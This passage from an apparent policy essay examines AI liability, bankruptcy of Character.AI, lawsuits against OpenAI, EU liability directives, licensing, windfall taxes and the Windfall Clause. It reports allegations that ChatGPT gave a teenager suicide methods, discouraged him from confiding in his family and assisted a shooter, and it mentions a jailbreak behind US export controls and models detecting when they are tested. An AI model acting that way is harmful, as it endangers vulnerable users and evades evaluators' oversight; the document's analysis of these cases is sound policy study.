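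Character.AI's costs alone would probably have bankrupted it. Bot Mutiny cites figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. In August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits can bring down an AI company. It is much better evidence that a company facing serious injury claims can turn out to be unable to pay damages, even if investors recently valued it highly. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

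A company's money can also go to its shareholders before anyone sues. In August 2024, six months after Setzer's death and two months before Garcia filed suit, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders. Much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders. Later claimants could not count on it, which is one reason it mattered that Garcia also sued Google and the founders.

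Character.ai auctioned its assets in December. According to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company owns. The two bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation, or roughly six months of losses at the August rate. The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

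The buyers do not intend to take on the injury claims. The company's court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), describes a sale of the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Smirks and Pangs signed a contract in November, when the price was $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this contract requires the court to find that the buyer has no liability for any user's interactions with the chatbots before the sale closes. If the court agrees, someone harmed by a chatbot in 2025 could not sue the new owner, even though it would run the same app with the same models.

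Such a person would instead have a claim on whatever remains in the old company, mainly the proceeds of the sale. US bankruptcy law puts secured lenders and the costs of the case first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left with other ordinary creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. If, for example, $40 million were left for ordinary creditors owed $50 million, they would receive 80 cents on the dollar. If injured users then established claims worth another $100 million, they and the other ordinary creditors would all receive about 27 cents on the dollar.

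Those numbers are illustrative. The company's announcement of the auction gives no figure for injured users, and Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the lawsuits would be treated. Claimants might recover more from insurance policies or from other defendants such as Google. Families who have settled are safer if they received their money before the bankruptcy, since any unpaid part of a settlement would normally become another claim on the limited fund.

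A buyer may even prefer a company to go bankrupt. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, relays a *Wired* report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that it could acquire parts of the business without the legal problems. The court notice mentions an agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing, which is consistent with that report but doesn't prove it.

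A coalition of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, has asked for a different remedy. On 20 November, it objected to the sale and asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models the company trained on it, as Jones explains. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set precedents for this by making companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In 2022, for example, it obtained such an order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children under 13. Losing a model could deter a company that has too little cash to fear damages. But the models are among the few things this company has to sell, so excluding them would probably leave less money for the people it harmed.

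### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is a far richer defendant, so the main uncertainty in its cases is whether claimants can establish liability. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that the company had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

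The dispute shows why causation is difficult to prove in such cases. The chat logs leave little doubt about what the system did, but they cannot establish what Raine would have done without it. A jury would have to weigh OpenAI's evidence of earlier distress and of the warnings against the parents' evidence that the safeguards failed to stop the harmful replies over months of conversations.

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to psychological harm, injury or death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The total is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT harms people, because most of the suits concern a single event. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bereaved families and the family of one wounded girl filed seven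 suits in April, and surviving teachers and students later filed another 30.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to alert the police. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Harrison Dupré, the company had considered alerting the police months earlier, after the shooter described scenes of mass violence to ChatGPT. Its leaders decided not to and deactivated the shooter's account, but the shooter then opened another.

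The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to a decision that identifiable people made after the company had noticed the danger, so they do not have to trace the harm to an obscure choice in a model's training. But courts do not usually require companies to protect strangers from a customer's crimes, and the plaintiffs would have to show that a warning would have led the police to prevent the attack. If the plaintiffs succeed, AI companies will have a strong reason to report threatening users. They might also have a reason to look less closely at what users write, because a company is harder to blame for ignoring a conversation it never reviewed.

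On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about its products' safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

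Suits about misleading claims avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. State consumer protection laws commonly let an attorney general seek penalties from a company that deceived the public, without proving that the deception led to a particular death. The penalties generally go to the state, so they can deter a company without compensating its victims.

The plaintiffs in these suits also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as part of their evidence of a false appearance of safety. If courts accept this argument, a voluntary promise could later have legal force that it lacked when the company made it. But a company that had promised nothing would not face that part of the claim, so the argument might discourage other companies from making promises.

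These are still allegations. The California courts have grouped many of the private cases under one judge, and Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider similar claims by the states. That makes conflicting rulings likely. A company could face damages in one state for a design that a court in another state considers reasonable.

### Changes to products after lawsuits

A lawsuit can change a company's conduct long before a court rules. After families sued, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health resources, according to Egypt Independent. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was a substantial concession for a company whose main product was conversation, and it addressed the danger Garcia had alleged, but it came a year after her suit and 20 months after her son's death.

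OpenAI moved faster, acknowledging in a post on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and introduced them on 29 September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can limit the hours of use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to both changes, but does not show how much. US senators had questioned Character.AI about its safety practices earlier in 2025, and in September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies about their chatbots' effects on young people. The suits also brought publicity, which might have prompted the changes even if the companies had expected to win in court.

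Even so, the changes are the best evidence in these cases that liability prevents harm. A software company can alter its product for every user within days, so a lawsuit over one death can protect millions of other people if the harm comes in many separate incidents and the early ones are bad enough to prompt a suit. A lawsuit comes too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. Both companies had also released their chatbots to teenagers without these safeguards, so the changes are not evidence that companies take precautions before anyone is hurt, which is what the economic theory predicts.

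### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest payment in these cases came from a copyright dispute in which nobody was physically hurt. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the authors' books was fair use, meaning a use of copyrighted work that needs no permission, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. In July Alsup allowed the authors to represent others in a class action, and within six weeks the two sides agreed in principle to settle.

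Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The first $300 million was due within days of the court's preliminary approval on 25 September, and the rest over two years. The first payment came more than four years after the first downloads, though most of that time had passed before anyone sued.

The settlement was about 0.8% of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that same month. But a company deciding whether to break the law should compare the expected penalty with the cost of obeying, not with its total value. At $20 each, the 482,000 books would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million. Even a 1% chance of having to pay $1.5 billion amounts to an expected penalty of $15 million, so buying the books would have been cheaper, leaving aside the work of scanning them.

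That calculation assumes that the company could have paid. In June 2021, when Anthropic downloaded its largest collection of pirated books, it had announced only $124 million in funding. If it could lose no more than that, the chance of liability would have had to exceed about 8% before buying the books became cheaper. A young company can also discount the risk because it will have little for claimants to take if it fails, and can settle for a small fraction of its value if it becomes enormously valuable. When speed matters, the gain from moving early can exceed the settlement. If using pirated books early on had added 1% to Anthropic's 2025 valuation, for example, the gain would have been $1.8 billion, more than the whole settlement.

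Fear of liability seems to have affected Anthropic, although not at the start. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less willing to train on pirated books for legal reasons, and in 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk and scanning them. It did so before the authors sued, which is the kind of anticipation the theory predicts. But it kept the pirated copies, and it settled the claims over them for $3,000 a book. That price gives companies that can now afford lawful copies a good reason not to repeat the mistake.

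The authors also had advantages that injured users lack. US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, without proving a loss. No comparable schedule exists for a death to which a chatbot contributed. The authors also had lists of files showing which books Anthropic had taken. For 482,000 books, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion, and the upper figure would have been around 40% of the company's value. With a class action approved and a trial approaching, Anthropic had a strong incentive to settle. Much of the pressure in the most successful AI lawsuit to date therefore came from a range of damages that legislators had set long before the copying took place.

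### Europe's two liability directives

The European Union has tried to make liability easier to prove by changing the rules before most cases arise. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, meant to help people harmed by AI bring claims based on fault, alongside a revision of the EU's product liability rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

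The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that companies place on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The revised directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can often sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

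Under these rules, a family in Garcia's position would not need to argue about whether an app is a product. Once the family had presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court could order the company to disclose relevant material, such as internal test results, subject to protections for trade secrets. If the company refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. If a product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm.

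Another presumption seems designed for complex technologies such as AI. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving the case, particularly because of its technical complexity, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

The directive leaves several gaps. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so European courts may have to draw a line similar to Judge Conway's between an app's design and the content of its conversations. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a biased hiring system has no claim under it, although the withdrawn directive could have helped. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

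For frontier AI, the most important limit is a defence that lets a manufacturer avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers may invoke it when nobody understood the risk. EU countries can restrict the defence for some types of product under certain conditions.

The new rules also do not ensure that a liable company can pay damages. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows countries to set up schemes to compensate people injured by insolvent companies, but does not require them to.

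## Rules and taxes written after harms or profits appear

Courts mostly apply existing rules, but legislatures can wait until harms or large profits appear and then write a new rule or tax. By waiting, they learn what went wrong or how much money there is to share, but by then the companies may be rich, popular and hard to control. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

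### The Collingridge dilemma

When a technology is new, governments can still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what they should change. Once the effects are plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge put it (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology as it spreads, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it as it is.

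The internet is a recent example. Katyal (2022), in *Lex Reformatica*, recalls that the first generation of internet law scholars deeply distrusted regulation, and that US law shielded websites from liability for what their users posted. Facebook later let advertisers hide housing ads from people of particular races. It agreed to change this in 2019, after civil rights groups sued, but by then its business was built on using personal data to target ads.

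AI companies are already acquiring political influence. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Anthropic has since given $20 million to a group that favours stronger rules.

Since 1980, late regulation has worked better than Collingridge's argument would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that rich countries did clean up their cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Regulators usually lost the first round or two of such fights and won later, as the damage became more obvious and the remedies cheaper. The article adds that this pattern counts as success only if the environment does not suffer sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

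The same article finds control hardest when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, which fairly describes general-purpose AI. It attributes nuclear power's good safety record partly to the small number of sites and the competence of their operators. Frontier AI shares some of that advantage, because a few companies train the most capable models in large data centres that a government can find and inspect. The advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

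### What waiting is worth

A simple example shows when waiting is better. Suppose one of two equally likely kinds of AI failure will cause $10 billion in harm. Each kind needs a separate precaution, which costs $3 billion and works completely if companies adopt it now. If the legislature waits, it will learn which kind is the real danger, but $2 billion of the harm will occur before its rule takes effect.

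| Policy | Average cost of precautions | Average harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require one precaution now | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Require both now | $6 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Wait, then require the right one | $3 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait, with only an even chance that the legislature acts | $1.5 billion | $4 billion | $2.5 billion |

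Waiting is best if the legislature is certain to act, because companies avoid paying for a precaution that nobody needs. In general, waiting beats requiring both precautions if:

**r × (s × H − c) > H − 2c**

Here H is the total harm, c is the cost of one precaution, s is the share of the harm that a later rule can still prevent, and r is the chance that the legislature passes one. With the numbers above, r has to exceed 80%. If the first failure is a catastrophe, s is close to zero, and a later rule would prevent almost none of the harm even if the legislature were certain to pass it. Profits are different because a company that earns a fortune this year will probably earn more next year. A late tax can still reach most of the money unless the company moves it or blocks the tax.

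The European Union's AI Act shows how a rule written in advance can require the wrong thing. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) criticises the European Commission's 2021 proposal because it required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large dataset meets that description, and even a good one becomes outdated as the world changes. Legislators softened the wording before they passed the Act. After ChatGPT's release, they also had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had left out. Kretschmer and colleagues would rely mainly on liability instead, as in the 1990s, when legislators generally held internet companies responsible only after a breach of the law.

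Some early duties are useful whichever danger turns out to be real. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, recommends a few narrow requirements, such as thorough documentation, that cost companies little and help regulators and courts later. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach by requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Such duties make it worthwhile to wait before regulating further, because they produce information that lawmakers can use when they do.

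Some proposals to hold off on regulation are early commitments to inaction rather than plans to wait and see. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1 in July. If it had survived, states could not have used new AI laws to respond to a disaster in 2030, whatever they had learned by then.

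### The case for licensing before deployment

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes acting before harm occurs by putting the burden of proof on companies. A firm would need a licence from a public authority before it could sell AI for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or policing. The authority could start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example by requiring proof once a system affected more than a million people. Licence fees would help pay for regulators that now have far less money than the companies they supervise.

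One of their arguments concerns bans on products that people have come to depend on. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a chatbot that many users treated as a friend or partner, and some of them suffered distress. The authority had to choose between leaving an unlawful product in use and hurting the people who relied on it. A regulator that examines a product before its release does not face this choice, because nobody depends on the product yet.

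A licence can also permit one use of a discovery and forbid another. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research in which a machine learning system found signs of Parkinson's disease in how people moved a computer mouse. They would let doctors use such a system for early diagnosis but refuse a licence to companies that wanted to discriminate against the people it identified. A lawsuit could compensate someone who lost a job this way but could not make the diagnosis private again.

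Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that licensing may be unworkable. A licensing system would require a dedicated agency, rules about which systems need a licence, and standards for testing them. These could take years to establish, so the harm they were meant to prevent might happen first. The paper also warns that licensing could burden small developers and useful safety research, leaving a few rich companies with even more of the market.

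Malgieri and Pasquale accept that their standard may not seem practical yet, so they would phase it in and require less of smaller companies whose systems pose less risk. This partly answers the objection about market power but leaves open what an examiner should test. Licensing can work when a product has a defined task, such as finding tumours in scans, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its developer may update it every few weeks. Bengio and colleagues also found that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A licence for such a model would therefore offer much weaker assurance than a licence for a medical device.

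Italy's experience with ChatGPT also weakens the argument against acting late. The same authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI withdrew the service and restored it four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data and adding an age check. A regulator that can suspend a product may get changes quickly even after millions of people have started using it.

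### US drug law after thalidomide

Drug regulation is the usual model for AI licensing, and the United States built its system largely in response to disasters. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The Act required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could normally begin selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object.

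In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The application was still pending in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research.

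By then Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for two years. His bill, introduced in April 1961, would have required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked and, to lower prices, to license their patents to competitors after three years. The industry fought it, and by July 1962 a Senate committee had weakened it badly. On 15 July *The Washington Post* published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. The Senate passed a much stronger bill without opposition in August, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article appeared.

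The Drug Amendments of 1962 required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. They also ended automatic approval, tightened control over experiments on patients, and made companies report side effects, but they left out the patent proposal. Kefauver had designed the reform for other reasons, and the thalidomide scandal supplied the votes to pass it. Some provisions, especially those on experiments, responded directly to thalidomide, but the central requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide was an effective sedative that was dangerous.

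This history supports both sides. Congress acted within months of a scandal, on an issue where a rich industry had been winning. But it could do so partly because a detailed bill was ready, and American children escaped the worst because an earlier law had let Kelsey delay the drug. West German regulators had no comparable power before thalidomide, and the country suffered thousands of cases. Despite this greater harm, West Germany responded more slowly. It tightened its rules in 1964 but did not require proof of safety and effectiveness before sale until it passed a new law in 1976.

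The late reform also had to deal with drugs that were already on the market. The FDA reviewed the effectiveness of those it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, many of which patients had bought for decades. A rule passed after a scandal can also be too strict. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the amendments for most of the fall. Later researchers have disputed how much of it was due to the law.

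### Windfall taxes in Norway and the United Kingdom

The best evidence on taxes passed after profits appear comes from oil. The world oil price roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974. Companies that had agreed to drill off Norway when oil was cheap could expect enormous profits, and in June 1975 the Norwegian parliament passed a special tax on those profits. Britain introduced a similar tax in 2022, after a sharp rise in energy prices that accelerated when Russia invaded Ukraine.

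| | Norway's special petroleum tax | UK Energy Profits Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | June 1975 | July 2022, for profits from 26 May |
| Rate at first | 25%, on top of ordinary tax of 50.8% | 25%, on top of existing taxes of 40% |
| Later rates | 35% in 1980, 30% in 1987, 50% in 1992 (when ordinary tax fell to 28%) | 35% in January 2023, 38% in November 2024 |
| Combined rate after these changes | 78% | 78% |
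| Planned end | None | December 2025 at first, later March 2030 |

Norway is a strong counterexample to the claim that a government must secure its share before companies expect a windfall. The oil companies had already signed their licences and spent heavily when the government imposed the tax. They were also formidable opponents, with Exxon's 1975 sales larger than Norway's economy. They objected, but paid the tax and kept investing. Norway later used revenue from petroleum taxes and the state's own shares in oil fields to build a national savings fund worth about $2 trillion.

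Norway's case is only partly "after the fact". In 1963, before anyone had found oil under its seabed, Norway declared that the state owned any oil there, so companies always needed its permission to extract it. The tax came after the price rise but before most of the profits. Norway produced more than 15 times as much oil in 2001, its peak year, as in 1975. The case therefore shows that a government can still act once a windfall is expected, but it is weaker evidence that a government can recover profits that companies have already made and distributed.

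The British levy was quick but less successful. The opposition Labour Party called for a windfall tax in January 2022. The government resisted, arguing that a tax would discourage investment, but announced one on 26 May. Parliament passed it seven weeks later. The levy did not apply to profits made before the announcement. It also left out most of what Shell and BP earned that year, because it covered only oil and gas extraction in the UK and its waters. A generous allowance for new investment further reduced what companies owed, and Shell said in October 2022 that it had not yet paid anything.

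Britain and Norway ended up with the same combined tax rate of 78%, but companies could plan around Norway's more easily. Norway has kept its rate there since 1992 and in effect bears the same share of companies' costs as it takes of their profits. Britain raised its windfall levy twice in under three years, repeatedly postponed the levy's end date and abolished its main investment allowance. Investors who have seen a government break a promise will expect it to do so again, a form of what economists call time inconsistency. In November 2025 the British government said that it would eventually replace the levy with a permanent charge of 35% on revenue from oil and gas sold above set prices, which would fix the formula for the next windfall in advance.

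### Whether a late tax could reach AI profits

Oil companies could leave Norway, but they could not take the oil with them, so any company that wanted to profit from a Norwegian field had to operate it under Norwegian law. An AI company's most valuable assets are its models, software and staff, and no government owns the resource from which it makes its money. It can assign the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have the rest of the business pay that subsidiary to use the software. In 2017 Google moved about €20 billion this way to Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax. It has since ended the arrangement. Many countries now apply a minimum tax of 15% to large multinationals, far below Norway's 78% tax on oil profits.

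Companies' ability to move abroad is a smaller problem for the United States, which taxes American companies on much of their foreign income and makes it hard for them to move their headquarters to avoid tax. Data centres and their power supplies are also expensive to relocate. If the largest AI profits go to American companies, the US government could probably tax them after they appear. The main obstacle would be the political resistance that O'Keefe and colleagues expect.

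Other countries can tax what AI companies sell to their residents, since customers stay where they are when a company changes its tax arrangements. Canada passed a similar tax on digital services in June 2024, charging large technology companies 3% of certain revenue earned from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later, the day before the first payments were due. The companies could not move their Canadian customers, just as oil companies could not move Norway's oil, but their home government was powerful enough to protect them. Norway's success is therefore a better guide to what the US government could do about AI profits than to what most other governments could do.

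### The export controls on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could remove an AI product from the market. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night to ensure it complied. The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026), after what Miller describes as a review of the security concerns (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

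According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but without a published finding, outsiders had no good way to judge which side was right.

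The episode counts against the view that governments lose control of AI once it is in wide use. By Anthropic's account, the order amounted to recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company complied within hours. However, customers could still use its other models, and removing one new product for 18 days is much easier than changing how a whole industry works.

The government could act quickly because Congress had already given the Commerce Department power over exports. That power is meant to keep technology from foreigners, so it was poorly suited to dealing with a faulty safeguard. The order did not apply to Americans, but they also lost access to the models, and no developer could have known beforehand what standard it had to meet. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.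 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, though Congress never voted for one.

### Proposals in Congress and a postponement in Europe

Three proposals before Congress would give such decisions a clearer legal basis. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

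Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most cautious about writing rules in advance, because it would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This is licensing in Malgieri and Pasquale's sense, although it would apply to the model itself and not to a particular use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

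The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This provision resembles the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, but would apply nationwide. It would not, by itself, ensure that developers had enough money to pay.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, several generations of models later. The drafts could still matter before any becomes law. Kefauver's bill had stalled until a scandal made it urgent, and Congress would now have detailed texts to work from if it had to respond to an AI disaster.

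A law passed early can still take effect late. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment moved the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

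The delay had a reasonable purpose, because companies cannot easily comply with requirements that nobody has finished defining. The same amendment also made the Act stricter by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people, a harm that had become much more visible since 2024. Legislators were using what they had learned, which is the main advantage of revising an early rule. But companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing from it for at least 16 months, while competitors that had bet on a postponement saved the expense. The next time the EU sets a deadline years ahead, more companies will have reason to make that bet.

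## Why future profits are cheapest to promise while they are unlikely

A government that taxes AI profits after they appear may have to fight a very rich company, or that company's home government, as Canada did. It would be easier to get the company's agreement before the profits exist. The Windfall Clause is the most detailed proposal for doing this. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might accept it because, when they sign, they are unlikely ever to have to pay.

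### The terms of the Windfall Clause

The clause is a contract between the AI company (the "signatory") and a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the public's benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would run the distributor. They lean towards spreading the money around the world, partly because a national tax mostly helps citizens of the country that collects it. The contract could not override tax law, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the payments.

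The amount the company owes each year depends on its profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the world economy's total yearly output. The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate on profit within the band | Total owed at the top of the band, as a share of all profit |
|---|---|---|
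| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 46.8% |

For example, a company whose profits equal 2% of world product pays nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the remaining 1%. It owes 0.209% of world product in total, or about a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as a proof of concept. They wanted a formula that met six criteria:

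- Outsiders can easily check what the company owes.
- The threshold rises with the world economy, so that ordinary growth does not turn an ordinary profit into a "windfall".
- The payments are large enough to make a real difference to problems such as mass unemployment.
- The company starts paying small amounts before it earns a windfall, which gives both sides practice and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.
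- The company always keeps more money when it earns more.
- Signatories can still compete with companies that have not signed.

In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world product, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm above 0.1%. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has since passed 0.1% too. It earned roughly $141 billion before tax in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, when world product was about $117 trillion. Nvidia would owe nothing on the first $117 billion and 1% of the remaining $24 billion, which is $240 million, or less than 0.2% of its profit. It would need to earn more than eight times as much to reach the 20% band. The payment would also depend on which estimate of world product the contract used, because each extra trillion dollars in the estimate would reduce the payment by $10 million.

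OpenAI would owe nothing, because it spends more than it earns. Any other developer that spends all its revenue on staff, computing and research would also owe nothing, however valuable its shares become. Its founders and early investors could grow very rich by selling those shares without the company ever owing a payment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a formula based on market value might work better, since managers cannot easily lower it without upsetting shareholders. But such a formula could require a company to pay in a year when it made no profit.

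### What signing early costs

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they expect world product to be $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). Under the illustrative rates it would owe $488.12 billion a year, and for simplicity they assume that it would owe this every year forever. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly what internet software companies pay for capital:

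**1% × $488.12 billion × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) = $649 million**

Multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay corresponds to a return of 11.1% a year, not 10%. The standard method divides by 1.1 for each year and gives a cost of about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

The corrected cost of $1.08 billion is still modest for a large technology company. It is 2.6 times what Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year (about $414 million in 2010 dollars), but a company signs the clause only once. At a 10% discount rate, $1.08 billion is equivalent to paying about $108 million a year forever, roughly a quarter of Gilead's donations that year.

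The promise costs the company much more if it waits until a windfall is likely and close. In the table, the yearly payment stays at $488.12 billion, and only the odds and the timing change.

| Chance of the windfall | First payment in 41 years | First payment in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.08 billion | $33 billion |
| 50% | $54 billion | $1.67 trillion |

A company with a 50% chance of a windfall in five years would therefore be giving up about 1,500 times as much as one with a 1% chance in 41 years. The better odds multiply the cost by 50, and the shorter wait by about 31. A board that might spend $1 billion to win goodwill would not spend $1.67 trillion.

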